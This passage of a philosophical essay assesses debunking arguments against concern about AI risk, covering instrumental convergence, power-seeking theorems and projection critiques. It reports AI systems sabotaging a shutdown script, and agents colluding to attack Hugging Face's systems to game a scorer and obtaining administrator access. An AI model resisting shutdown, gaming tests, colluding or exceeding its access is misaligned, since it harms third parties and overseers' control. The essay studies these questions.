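### The six conditions

These arguments yield six conditions for a sound debunking argument. Kahane's paper contains all six, at least implicitly, though not as a list.

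1. A definite target: the argument names the belief and the people who hold it.
2. A real cause: there is evidence that the proposed cause operates in these people, and it explains their belief better than rival causes do.
3. An off-track cause: it would have produced the belief whether or not the belief was true.
4. No independent support: the belief has no other adequate grounds.
5. A proportionate conclusion: the argument claims no more than its premises give.
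6. One standard for both sides: the debunker applies the same tests to the opposite belief.

A debunking argument needs a specific target belief, because one fact can be irrelevant to one belief and excellent evidence for another. Vavova's example is Elise, who was born in San Francisco. Her birthplace may have influenced her views on gay rights without bearing on whether those views are true, but it bears directly on anyone's belief about where she was born. The argument also needs evidence about the particular people whose belief it targets. A critic might find good evidence that AI executives exaggerate in public and then use it to dismiss the private estimates of academics who have never worked for a company, even though the evidence isn't about those academics.

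A debunking argument must identify the real cause of a belief. This requirement responds to Kahane's complaint about writers who propose a surprising hypothesis about where a view came from, start treating it as established, and end by regarding the view as discredited. We can think of several plausible explanations for almost any belief, and one of them will usually be that the believer came across good reasons. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* argues that if people sometimes recognise good moral reasons, an explanation of their moral beliefs that mentions only evolution and culture will be as misleading as a similar explanation of competent mathematical beliefs.

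Better evidence would show that people who are more exposed to the cause hold the belief more often, even when they know the same arguments. Cohen had evidence of roughly this kind. Street acknowledges that she has less than she would like, and asks readers to treat her argument as conditional on evolutionary speculations that she thinks are probably right in outline.

Kahane allows that debunkers needn't establish a particular evolutionary story, as long as some such story is likely to be true and none of the likely ones involves a truth-tracking process. He suggests it may be enough to show that this is significantly more plausible than the belief having come from a truth-tracking process. A debunker who lists possible causes of concern about AI risk can't rely on this concession if one of the likely causes is that people noticed a danger.

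A cause can strongly influence a belief without being off-track. Suppose a man goes to the doctor about a mole because he is an anxious person. His anxiety might make him think that every mole is cancer, in which case his belief is no evidence about this one. But it might instead make him examine his skin more often than other people do, and so find real cancers sooner. A survey that found people concerned about AI to be unusually anxious would be compatible with both possibilities. To decide between them, we would have to ask whether the same anxious people would still expect AI catastrophe if the facts about AI were reassuring.

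Asking what people would believe if a claim were false can be awkward, and it makes no sense for claims that couldn't have been false, such as those of mathematics. The reasoning behind instrumental convergence may be partly like this, since it concerns what would help an agent reach its goals. In such cases we can ask instead whether the cause would have produced the belief regardless of how good the reasoning was. In Vavova's priming experiment, for example, the cues affected how people read the data but had nothing to do with whether pets help the elderly.

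A debunker has to address any independent support for a belief, because good reasons can sustain a belief that began badly. Only adequate support can do this, so the debunker usually has to do some first-order work and explain what is wrong with the other side's arguments. The exception is a belief that rests on intuition alone. If somebody debunks that intuition, Kahane sees little point in looking for another justification, since we normally look for one because we already have some reason to think the belief is true. This applies to someone who has only a gut feeling that AI will end badly, but not to someone who relies on an argument.

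A debunking argument's conclusion has to be proportionate. Kahane says that debunking a belief can at most raise the relative justification of its opposite. The conclusion should also match how strongly the belief was influenced. If evolution has affected only some of our values, and we can roughly tell how much, Kahane thinks the result is "a proportional lowering of justification" rather than scepticism. Vavova adds that people generally can't correct for an influence unless they know how it affected them. Someone who learns only that stress distorts her forecasts doesn't know whether to raise or lower them.

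A debunking argument can be worth making even if it doesn't show that a belief should be given up. Silva (2018), in *Etiological information and diminishing justification*, argues that information about a belief's origin can by itself reduce the belief's justification, as when a theist learns that her belief is due to a religious upbringing. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, describes "gray cases" in which learning that an irrelevant factor influenced a belief is worrying but doesn't justify giving up the belief. He thinks the discovery can then be a reason to investigate further.

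The demand for one standard arises because people use debunking arguments against their opponents to support their own beliefs. Kahane says that before citing an influence that doesn't track the truth to debunk an opponent's belief, you should at least rule out that the same influence, or a similar one, shaped your own. Singer suggests that people may think as they do about euthanasia because they grew up in a society that Christianity had dominated for two thousand years. Friedrich Nietzsche would have replied that Singer's utilitarianism is itself a residue of Christian morality.

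An argument could satisfy the other conditions even if the person who gave it had never examined their own beliefs. It would still show that the target belief was unjustified, but it couldn't show that the opposite belief was better justified, which is usually what the debunker wants to show in a dispute. Applying the same standard to both sides can still favor one of them. In Vavova's story about Quine and Ayer, for example, Cohen applies the same test to both universities and Harvard does worse.

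### When bias makes weak arguments look strong

A debunking argument could undermine concern about AI risk even though concerned people have published many arguments for their view. Intelligent people can find arguments for almost anything they want to believe, and a bias that produces a belief will probably also make the arguments for it look better than they are. If that has happened here, the published arguments are post hoc rationalisation and don't count as independent support.

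The priming experiment shows that this can happen. The participants had data and would have sincerely said that it was why they believed in pet therapy. That would not have defended their belief, because the cues worked by changing how convincing the data seemed.

Whether the reply succeeds depends on how the same data look to people without the bias. Suppose, to add some invented numbers to Vavova's case, that the researchers primed half of the participants and all of those found the data convincing. If only 20 per cent of the others did, a participant who was convinced has about an 83 per cent chance of having been primed. She has also learned that most people who weren't primed aren't persuaded by the data, so she should stop relying on her own reading. If 90 per cent of the others found the data convincing, the chance that she was primed is still about 53 per cent, but this hardly matters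 because nearly everyone who wasn't primed came to the same conclusion, and she can rely on their judgement instead of hers.

The way to test a charge of rationalisation is to give the argument to people who don't have the alleged bias, such as people with no money at stake if the bias is a financial interest in AI, or people who don't read science fiction if it is a taste for the genre. They need to know enough to find a mistake, and they have to examine the argument for themselves. They also mustn't have a strong bias in the other direction, as investors would if they make more money when people aren't worried about AI.

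It also helps to assess each step of the case for AI catastrophe separately, because a charge of rationalisation is more plausible against some steps than others. Anyone can check that a switched-off machine can't finish translating a library, whatever they feel about machines. It is much harder to judge whether a future system will plan so well that it foresees its overseers' attempts to stop it, so hopes and fears can influence the answer more. People can test themselves for this by trying the same form of reasoning on a subject they don't care about. If someone accepts that companies with very different aims all find money useful, but rejects the parallel claim about machines, they should be able to explain the difference.

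An alleged bias is harder to test if everybody has it. If all humans tend to see minds where there are none, we can't find a panel of readers without the tendency. The check then has to rely on something other than people's impressions, such as a proof, an experiment or a record of successful predictions.

Kahane distinguishes whether someone's belief *is* justified from whether it *could* be, perhaps by reasons that are already available. Showing that people rationalised their belief answers only the first question. Someone who read their argument without knowing who wrote it would still have to decide whether it was any good.

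A debunker can't assume that the argument for concern about AI risk is weak and infer that bias must have made it look strong. That is a form of Bulverism, which means assuming a view is wrong and then explaining why people hold it. Bias could just as easily have produced the debunker's own impression that the argument is weak.

### A successful case: symptoms and electromagnetic fields

Some people feel ill around electrical devices and believe that weak electromagnetic fields are the cause. Researchers used to call this condition electromagnetic hypersensitivity. One can doubt this explanation and still accept that the symptoms are real. For the people affected, the main evidence for it is that they have felt unwell after being near a device.

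Some people believe that electromagnetic fields cause their symptoms. According to *Electrohypersensitivity*, an overview of the research, a substantial share of them say they react within minutes, which makes the belief unusually easy to test. In a provocation study, researchers expose volunteers to a real field on some occasions and to a sham on others, when the equipment emits no test signal. If the study is double-blind, neither the volunteers nor the researchers who deal with them know when the field is real. If the fields cause the symptoms, the volunteers should feel worse when the field is on.

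Rubin, Das Munshi and Wessely (2005), in *Electromagnetic hypersensitivity*, searched for every study of this kind to find out whether people who report sensitivity are better than others at detecting fields, and whether they report more symptoms when a field is present. Their review covered 31 blind or double-blind studies. A 2010 update, *Idiopathic environmental intolerance attributed to electromagnetic fields (formerly 'electromagnetic hypersensitivity')*, added 15 more, for a total of 46 studies and 1,175 volunteers who reported sensitivity.

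Van Moorselaar (2017) summarises these reviews and one other as finding no evidence that sensitive people were better at detecting fields under double-blind conditions. *Do people with idiopathic environmental intolerance attributed to electromagnetic fields display physiological* (2011) reports that double-blind experiments had also found no association between the presence of a field and the symptoms sensitive people reported. The *Electrohypersensitivity* overview cites a more recent review of 40 provocation studies, which also concluded that volunteers couldn't identify exposures better than chance.

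The target here is the specific belief, among people who report sensitivity, that short exposure to weak fields brings on their symptoms. The trials don't test other beliefs about electromagnetic fields, such as the belief that using a phone for decades causes cancer.

The trials are strongest as evidence that the belief's cause is off-track. They switch the field on and off while keeping the volunteers' other circumstances the same, and the volunteers' reports don't follow the change. Whatever makes them think a field is affecting them can evidently do so when the field is off. Nobody can run such a trial for AI catastrophe, because we can't remove the danger and see whether concerned people stop worrying. A debunker in that debate has to rely on less direct evidence.

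The trials provide less evidence about the real cause. One candidate is the nocebo effect, in which expecting harm produces symptoms. To test for it, researchers have to vary both what people expect and what they receive. Eltiti, Wallace and colleagues (2007) did this in *Does Short-Term Exposure to Mobile Phone Base Station Signals Increase Symptoms*, with an open test, in which participants knew whether a signal like that of a phone mast was on, followed by double-blind tests. A difference in symptoms that appears in the open test but not in the double-blind tests would suggest that expectation is the cause.

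But Kahane's concession applies here. We don't need to know which cause is at work if none of the likely ones responds to the field. A different cause might still vindicate part of a person's belief. For example, if a transformer's hum gives someone a headache, she is right that the transformer makes her ill and wrong only to blame its field.

A trial of brief exposures can't show whether there is other, independent evidence for the belief. According to the overview, observational research on long-term exposure to radio-frequency fields has also found no indication of a link with non-specific symptoms, though with lower certainty. Long-term experiments are usually impossible for ethical and practical reasons.

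The trials can support a stronger conclusion than an ordinary debunking argument, because they are also first-order evidence about the effects of fields. If short exposures caused noticeable symptoms in most of these people, dozens of trials should have detected it. Because they didn't, the belief loses the support that personal experience seemed to give it, and there is also a reason to think it is false. Kahane's schema alone would have established only the loss of support. An average could still hide a few people who do react, unless researchers test the same individuals many times.

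Critics of the trials think even this claims too much. *The Critical Importance of Molecular Biomarkers and Imaging* objects that the tests rely on subjective reports, and that in some cases the researchers hadn't removed every other source of fields from the room. The first objection is weak when the belief being tested is about what makes people feel ill. It is stronger against the claim that the fields have no effect on the body at all, though Eltiti and colleagues also measured heart rate, blood volume pulse and skin conductance. Stray fields could explain why volunteers couldn't tell a real exposure from a sham, but only if the background level was already enough to affect them, which researchers can check by measuring that level.

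Schmiedchen, Driessen and Oftedal (2019), in *Methodological limitations in experimental studies on symptom development*, reviewed flaws in the experiments that might have produced false positives or false negatives. Dropout is one possible source of error. In the trial by Eltiti and colleagues, 12 of the 56 sensitive participants withdrew after the first session, compared with 6 of the 120 others. If those who left were the most sensitive, the later tests would have missed the people most likely to show an effect.

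The method applies the same standard to both sides. If volunteers had reliably picked out the real exposures, the same trials would have refuted the doctors who attributed the symptoms to imagination, and those doctors would have had to explain why they had been so sure.

Van Moorselaar notes that it is unclear whether results like these lead participants to reconsider their sensitivity. By Kahane's standard, they have reason to reconsider it, at least for short exposures. A volunteer who felt certain that the field was on, and then learns that it was off about half the times they felt this way, can no longer treat that feeling as evidence that the field is on.

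## Is the fear of power-seeking AI a projection of human drives?

Critics who explain the fear of AI can't run a trial like the ones on electromagnetic fields, so they usually argue from resemblance. They notice that the feared machine behaves like something familiar and conclude that the fear is projection, which means unknowingly attributing one's own traits or motives to something else. They disagree about what people are projecting. Ted Chiang thinks it is capitalism. Pinker and the scientists Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador think it is an urge to dominate that humans owe to evolution. The writer Venkatesh Rao and the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad think it is the more basic experience of being a self that wants things.

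All three explanations come mixed with claims about machines, so it helps to set each one out in steps.

### Capitalism

Chiang, who writes science fiction, starts from an example that Elon Musk gave in 2017. An AI with the task of picking strawberries keeps redesigning itself to pick more, until it destroys civilisation and turns the whole surface of the Earth into strawberry fields. Most people find this absurd, and Chiang asks why so many technologists don't. His answer goes roughly like this:

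1. Technologists imagine a superintelligent AI that pursues one goal without restraint and ignores what it destroys.
2. The idea of superintelligence is so vague that nothing in it favours this picture over others, such as a benevolent genie or a mathematician absorbed in theorems.
3. Technology companies pursue growth in just this way, and the people who run them share the attitude.
4. So technologists have unconsciously modelled the AI on their own companies.
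5. So their fear reflects their inability to see moderation as a virtue, and needn't reflect a real threat.

Step 4 is the psychological claim, but the argument also needs the first-order claim in step 2. If there were good reason to expect a superintelligent system to behave this way, technologists might have noticed that reason rather than projecting. Chiang makes another first-order point when he says he used to find it odd that these imaginary machines could solve problems no human could, yet couldn't step back and ask whether their plan was a good idea, as nearly every adult has done.

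He doesn't think anyone is lying. He rejects the theory that technology companies stir up fear of AI to distract people from how they make money, because Mark Zuckerberg, who would gain from such a distraction, was complacent about AI.

### Dominance

Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, wrote that stories of AI disaster project an "alpha-male psychology" onto the concept of intelligence. He developed the point in Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots* (2018), an extract from his book *Enlightenment Now*. LeCun, who was then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and Zador, a neuroscientist, made much the same case in *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019). Their shared argument has five steps:

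1. Intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal, and it doesn't supply the goal.
2. Humans want to dominate one another because natural selection put that want into the same brains as their intelligence.
3. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they will have no such want unless somebody gives it to them.
4. People who expect AI to take over have mistaken a feature of their own species for a feature of intelligence.
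5. So the expectation is unfounded.

Steps 1 to 3 are about machines and evolution. If they are enough to show that AI won't seek control, that conclusion holds whether or not anyone has projected human drives onto AI. Step 4 then explains why clever people believed otherwise, which is the supporting role Korman thinks debunking can play.

People concerned about AI risk accept step 1. Bostrom calls a version of it the orthogonality thesis, which says that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence. He uses it to argue that a very capable machine might have a goal nobody wants it to have. So the disagreement is about whether a machine with no wish to dominate could still take control as a means to something else.

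Pinker's 2015 essay also gives some basis for Alexander's complaint that people attribute the fear to maleness. Pinker wrote that it is "telling" how few techno-prophets imagine AI developing along female lines, able to solve problems without wanting to annihilate anyone. Alexander's version is cruder, since Pinker's remark is about what the prophets imagine. But readers will naturally take "telling" to mean that this reveals something about the prophets themselves.

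LeCun and Zador attribute the projection to humans in general. They speculate that if we had evolved from orangutans, which live mostly alone, or from elephants, whose females live in close cooperative groups, we might not link intelligence with dominance so readily.

### Selfhood

Rao, in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, accepts that AI can cause accidents, as bridges and chemicals can. He objects to the idea that AI is dangerous in some special way, and thinks people arrive at it as follows:

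1. Words such as "intelligence" and "intention", as we use them of people, only make sense for something that has experiences.
2. People who fear AI never show that a computer has experiences. They take some measure that is rising, such as how many moves ahead a program can look, and extrapolate from it to a "superintelligence".
3. They then treat this imagined thing as a self with intentions of its own, which somebody must align with ours.
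4. So their fear deserves about as much attention as a fear of ghosts.

In a short post called *Lemoine Syndrome*, Harnad argues more bluntly that people who fear an AI will "want" to avoid being unplugged are projecting. Humans evolved a capacity for reading minds, he says, and they apply it to things that have none. In his view, AI doesn't feel, so it doesn't want anything, and it only follows its users' orders, "even when the algorithm runs amok".

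That last clause is a large concession, since an algorithm running amok is what concerned people fear. A chess program defends its king without feeling anything about it, and a player who predicts this isn't confused. In the argument about being switched off, "want" need not mean more than it would for the chess program. A reader of Rao on the forum LessWrong made the same objection, that consciousness has very little to do with AI fears as people there usually describe them.

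Rao brings in experience because he thinks an agent needs a coherent picture of a world, with itself in it, before it can act effectively. He thinks a program that has learned only from scraped internet text, such as GPT-3 or the image generator DALL-E 2, can't form one. Developers now also train systems by having them act in software environments and rewarding success, so this premise fits current systems less well. When a reader pressed him about future robots, Rao answered that aligning them would be ordinary risk management, closer to "aligning" with sharks or the virus that causes Covid-19, but that virus killed millions of people without being a self.

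### Alexander's reply to Chiang

Alexander answered Chiang in a 2018 Slate Star Codex post, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. As a psychiatrist, he says, he is very reluctant to conclude that a patient is projecting unless he knows the patient well. He has seen people suggest that a woman who says her husband hates their children may hate them herself, and then be shocked to find that the husband is abusing the children.

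His main objection is that anyone can find resemblances like Chiang's, even for true theories. The same reasoning would suggest that Einstein pictured stars that suck in everything around them because he was a superstar who helped science departments suck up resources from the humanities. It would also suggest that physicists discovered nuclear chain reactions because they were living through one, in which a small discovery led to a letter to the president, and the letter to a bomb, and that Watson and Crick proposed a molecule of two intertwined strands because they worked closely together.

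These jokes illustrate a sound point about evidence. If an inventive critic can find a striking resemblance whether or not anyone is projecting, then finding one is hardly evidence of projection, because its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

Alexander also thinks this particular resemblance has an obvious explanation. A corporation and a superintelligent AI would both be non-human optimisers, pushing hard towards one measurable result. Facebook's employees know that users value their offline friendships, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. I think this explanation damages Chiang's argument more than the jokes do. Someone who has watched a firm pursue one metric while harming everyone else has seen a real case of a powerful system with a badly chosen goal. If that experience makes technologists worry about AI, it may help them notice a danger, much as an anxious man may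 find a real cancer because he checks his skin.

Several commenters thought Alexander had missed the point. They read Chiang as saying that capitalism is dangerous for the reasons billionaires think AI is dangerous, which doesn't imply that AI is safe. There is good support for this reading. Chiang was writing for a series about the forces that had shaped people's lives in 2017, and much of the essay is about Uber's car loans, Google's market power and the lack of regulation. Salon (2017) likewise took his question to be whether predatory capitalism might finally destroy life on Earth.

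But Chiang also says that the fears don't have to reflect a real threat, and he offers another explanation for them. He adds that recent progress in AI doesn't make him worry about a superintelligence "waking up". So the essay contains a debunking argument, even if that isn't its main purpose. A reader who takes it purely as a criticism of capitalism can accept nearly all of it and still worry about AI.

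### Where the worry began

Alexander's other objection is that Chiang's explanation wrongly assumes the worry comes from Silicon Valley. Alexander says it came from Bostrom, at Oxford, and from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who he thinks was living in Chicago at the time. The philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before the technology billionaires did.

The worry is much older than that. Alan Turing said in a 1951 talk that thinking machines would soon outstrip us, and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener published an article on the moral consequences of automation. Its subtitle, as the essayist Gwern lists it, contains a warning that learning machines may develop unforeseen strategies "at rates that baffle their programmers". Wiener advised us to be quite sure that the purpose we put into a machine is the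 one we really want. Good, in the 1965 paper that described runaway improvement, added the condition that the machine would have to be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

None of these men can have been projecting the habits of Facebook or Uber. Pinker's objection still applies to Turing's remark, because Turing expected more capable machines to take control but didn't say why they would want to. The objection doesn't apply to Wiener's warning, since his machine does harm by carrying out the purpose its makers gave it.

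Steve Omohundro's work complicates this history. In 2008 he published the first systematic argument that very different AI systems would share drives such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources. He was working in Palo Alto, in Silicon Valley, and he modelled an AI as the rational agent of economic theory, which always chooses whatever best serves its goals. A defender of Chiang could say that capitalism influenced the worry through this model. That is a better hypothesis than the one about billionaires, because it identifies a particular assumption that might be wrong. But economists use the same model to predict what people and firms do, with some success, so it isn't obvious that it misleads us about machines.

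The dates also don't fully answer Chiang's question. He asked why so many technologists in 2017 found the danger believable, and an idea's origin doesn't explain who takes it up later.

### Does the worry need human drives?

Omohundro's argument, an early form of instrumental convergence, is meant to show the danger without assuming that machines have any human drive. The step from goals to means does seem to avoid that assumption. A program that plans a lorry's route will send it to a petrol station if the tank is low, and we can explain this without supposing that the program loves petrol. The same is true of the machine that has to keep running to translate its library, however it came to exist. So pointing out that machines didn't evolve doesn't answer this step.

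To conclude that there will be a catastrophe, though, we need to know how far a machine would go. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people tend to run together:

- Goal realisation: certain things, such as power, would make a wide range of goals more likely to succeed.
- Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
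- Catastrophic goal pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if successful, would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent can find power useful and still refuse to do some things to get it. So the argument for AI catastrophe has to show that the machine would care very little about what it destroyed.

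The usual argument for this is that training will leave AI systems with the wrong goals. Thorstad agrees that this happens on a small scale. Researchers rewarded one simulated agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it put a bucket over its head. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. But a machine that slightly overvalued green tea would also have a wrong goal, and it wouldn't threaten anyone. He thinks nobody has shown that the errors will be large enough for an AI to find the loss of human control acceptable.

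He also doubts that capable systems would take instructions as literally as the strawberry picker does. He told the language model GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. In the Popular Science extract, Pinker similarly argues that such scenarios refute themselves, because they require an AI clever enough to rewire brains but stupid enough to misunderstand a simple request. He considers weighing conflicting goals and understanding what a speaker means to be part of intelligence.

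Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raised a more abstract form of this objection in 2021, arguing that the case for existential risk seems to rely on two different meanings of "intelligence". The claim that AI will overtake us is about general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals, while the claim that any goal can go with any level of intelligence is about the narrower skill of finding means to a given end.

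People concerned about AI risk reply that understanding what someone wants is different from caring about it, as Alexander's example of Facebook suggests. They can also argue that a machine might reflect on its goals and decide to keep them, since it would have only its present goals to judge by. And if skill at finding means were enough to outplan people in business, science and war, this narrower kind of intelligence would be dangerous by itself. Whether it would be enough depends on what machines can do, so philosophers can't settle the question by defining "intelligence".

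Some researchers have tried to prove that AI systems will seek power. Thorstad concentrates on a model that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, in which an agent moves between states and gets a reward in each one. They define power as roughly the ability to achieve good outcomes later, whatever the rewards turn out to be:

power of a state = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of (V − R)

R is the reward for being in the state now, and V is the total reward from following the best plan from there on. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward is worth if it comes one step later. The formula averages over all the reward functions the agent might have, weighted by how likely each one is. Roughly, the theorem is that a state with more possible futures has at least as much power as one with fewer, for most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states.

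A simple example shows how a machine could prefer to stay on without fearing death. Suppose it can end up in any one of ten lasting states, one of which is being switched off, and it has to stay on to reach the other nine. If we rank the states by value in every possible order, with no ties, being switched off comes first in a tenth of the rankings. In the other nine tenths, a machine that cares only about where it ends up will prefer to stay on.

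Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with what he calls Dreamland, a network of harmless states that the machine can enter but never leave. Suppose Dreamland contains 81 lasting states in which the machine counts sheep. With the nine left from before, there are now 90 states, and by the same reasoning the machine goes off to count sheep in 90 per cent of the orders. Defenders could accept this, but then the danger is easy to remove. Or they could say that a sophisticated machine would see that all the sheep-counting is much the same. In that case, we can't learn what machines prefer by counting states, so we can't show that they would resist being switched off that way either.

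He adds that a machine acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. The theorem would predict behaviour only if training were about as likely to produce one ordering as another, and developers try hard to make sure it isn't.

J. Dmitri Gallow also assumes that an agent's desires are picked at random, and he also finds that such agents tend to keep their options open. But Thorstad reports that Gallow thinks disempowering humanity might close off options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a middle position. He finds at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks the claim may predict little, because we often can't tell which option gives an agent more power until we know its goals. He makes an exception for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute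 power, which are the agents that people concerned about AI risk have in mind.

This dispute decides whether the projection argument can meet the fourth condition, that the belief has no other adequate support. If instrumental convergence gives good grounds for concern, then people who rely on it have a reason for their belief that involves no projection, even if capitalism or testosterone first drew them to the subject. If it gives no good grounds, a projection argument could help explain why so many people find it convincing, but a critic such as Thorstad will already have shown that it fails without appealing to anyone's psychology. Thorstad also concludes only that the leading arguments don't establish catastrophic goal pursuit, which could still be fairly likely. At present I think instrumental convergence supports some concern about AI, though not confidence that there will be a catastrophe,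 and that this is enough support for the projection argument to fail the fourth condition.

### What AI agents did in 2025 and 2026

When Pinker published his book in 2018, he could add that no AI program had made a move towards taking over the lab. But in 2025 Palisade Research reported that several language models had sabotaged a script that would have shut them down in the middle of a task. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind investigated the test and found that the models they tried complied once the instructions clearly said that allowing the shutdown took priority. On their reading, the models had been trying to finish the task under unclear instructions rather than to preserve themselves.

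A far more serious case came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on how well they could break into practice software attacked the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Investigators from the evaluation organisation METR went to OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports the results. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

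The test's developers had accidentally given many of the agents impossible tasks, so these agents looked for a way to fool the program that scored their work. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that program worked. (Statements about an agent's motives here refer to its written reasoning and actions, and leave open whether it feels anything.) Along the way, agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's systems.

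The agents appeared to be aiming for a passing score, and they sought information, access and allies because these would help them get it. These aims were nothing like an alpha male's. Instrumental convergence predicts this behavior, at least as far as Thorstad's second claim. The behavior is much weaker evidence about his third claim, and METR didn't investigate whether the agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances.

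The case also weakens the argument that capable systems will know better. GPT-4o told Thorstad that it wouldn't give everyone tumours to find a cure sooner, but that only shows what it says when asked. METR found that OpenAI's agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, yet most of those that could join it did.

The incident can also be seen as an engineering failure. Somebody set the agents impossible tasks, and the agents shared software that wasn't designed to keep its users apart. Correcting either mistake would probably have prevented the attack, and Rao could say that the remedy is the ordinary risk management he recommends. One of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, and a reader suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was "trying very hard to complete the task". But Wiener and Omohundro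 described the danger in almost the same terms. Calling the incident an engineering failure does count against the idea that the agents had a dark desire of their own. But it doesn't show whether engineers will keep catching such failures in more capable systems, which is what the two sides disagree about.

### Human tendencies learned from human text

All three projection arguments assume that machines lack the human traits people see in them. That was a safe assumption about a chess program, but language models learn from a huge amount of human writing, much of it by and about people who compete, deceive and hold on to power. If a model picks up some of these tendencies, it is reasonable to predict that it will behave like a human.

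Some of the agents' behaviour did look human. METR found that they were generally inclined to help their "peers", that some took risks with their own tasks to benefit the group, and that many expressed great excitement on discovering one another. Wanting company isn't obviously useful for passing a test, so the agents may have learned it from human text. An obvious alternative is that rewards in training taught them to cooperate and to cheat. METR's inquiry didn't cover how the behaviour arose, but The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already suggested experiments that remove parts of the training data to see what changes. Until somebody runs them, the human-text explanation is only a plausible guess.

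Human writing is also full of scruples, and models may learn those too. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* paraphrases one agent that decided another agent's activity was malicious and stayed out of it. So we can't tell whether to be more or less worried about a model just from the fact that it learned from people. But because models learn from people, Pinker, LeCun and Zador can't rule out a drive in a machine merely by pointing out that the machine didn't evolve.

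Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety goes further and argues that AI systems are subject to natural selection too. According to Human Progress, he argues that competition between companies and between armies already selects among AI systems and will make them selfish. This seems too quick, because the result depends on what the competition rewards. Breeders selected dogs for many generations and got animals that mostly do as people tell them. Customers may also prefer obedient systems, though a company in a hurry might favour systems that get results and are careless about how.

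### How the projection argument scores

| Condition | Capitalism | Dominance | Selfhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A definite target | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
| 2. A real cause | Not met | Not met | Partly met |
| 3. An off-track cause | Doubtful | Doubtful | Probably met |
| 4. No independent support | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| 5. A proportionate conclusion | Mostly met | Not met | Not met |

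All three versions apply to the belief that an AI will resemble a ruthless company, a tyrant or a person. Some people believe this, and many of them probably got the idea from films. But someone who calmly estimates the risk from badly specified goals believes something else. Chiang's explanation also doesn't apply to people who have never worked in technology.

On the second condition, Chiang's only evidence is a resemblance. He could test his explanation by checking whether people inside the industry worry more than outsiders who know the same arguments, and whether the most ruthless executives worry most. His own example of Zuckerberg counts slightly against it. If the dominance version is about a male drive, women who know the arguments should find them less convincing than men do. If it is about a drive the whole species shares, there is nobody to compare us with. Harnad and Rao have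 a stronger case, because people do see minds in things that talk to them. But they still have to show that this habit produces the belief about catastrophe, since it might just as easily lead people to trust a friendly chatbot.

People would probably project human drives onto AI whether or not it was dangerous, so this habit is a good candidate for an off-track cause of the fear. But experience of ruthless companies may be informative, and so may knowledge of how humans behave, if models learn from humans.

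The fourth condition fails for anyone who relies on instrumental convergence, but it may hold for someone who has only a vague picture of robots that want to rule. That person should give up the picture, and could then look at the arguments.

Chiang concludes only that the fears needn't reflect a real threat. Pinker goes further and calls them a waste of emotional energy, and Rao compares them with a fear of hell. Explaining where the fear came from can't justify these stronger verdicts, so they depend on what Pinker and Rao say about machines. Pinker's point that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate is a good reply to Turing's 1951 remark, but it doesn't answer Wiener, whose machine could be dangerous without that wish.

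## Is the worry status anxiety among people prized for their intelligence?

Wiener had been a famous child prodigy, and Turing, Good and Bostrom also became known for their intellects. A critic who gives up on projection as an explanation could instead attribute their worry to status anxiety, the fear of losing one's rank or the quality on which it rests. People who are used to being the cleverest in the room have a particular reason to dread a cleverer machine.

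### Intelligence and rank

In *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020), Stephen Cave of the University of Cambridge provides historical background for this suggestion, arguing that people have used the concept of intelligence to justify rank. Aristotle argued that some people are born to rule and others to serve, and that the rulers are the ones who possess reason. He thought that men had more of it than women, and people who work with their minds more than people who work with their bodies.

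Christian Europe mostly valued piety above cleverness, and its kings justified their rule by appealing to God or inheritance. Cave thinks Aristotle's idea returned in the seventeenth century because republicans needed an alternative to hereditary rule and colonial powers needed an excuse for conquest. In 1869 Francis Galton, who later coined the word "eugenics", tried to show that people inherit their mental ability and that it decides who succeeds in life. The psychologists who popularized intelligence testing in America were active in the eugenics movement. One of them, Carl Brigham, created the American university admission test, the SAT. He ranked the "races" by intelligence in 1923 and later admitted that his analysis had no basis.

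Cave uses this history to explain the fear of superintelligent machines in two ways. The first applies to everyone in the West, because a culture that has long treated the more intelligent as natural masters will easily imagine intelligent machines enslaving us. The second applies to an elite of privileged white men, who have justified their position for centuries by claiming superior intelligence and so "have the most to lose" when something more intelligent appears. They would have to hand their position to the machines or give up the idea that intelligence entitles anyone to it. Cave says people outside the elite might be less concerned because people who claim to be their superiors already oppress them.

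The argument about the elite builds on an observation by Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI. In her 2016 New York Times article *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem*, she called the worry about superintelligence a distraction from the discrimination that existing systems cause. In a passage that Boing Boing reproduced, she wrote that "the loudest voices debating the potential dangers of superintelligence are affluent white men". She added that perhaps the biggest threat to them is an artificially intelligent apex predator, whereas people who already face bias are under threat now.

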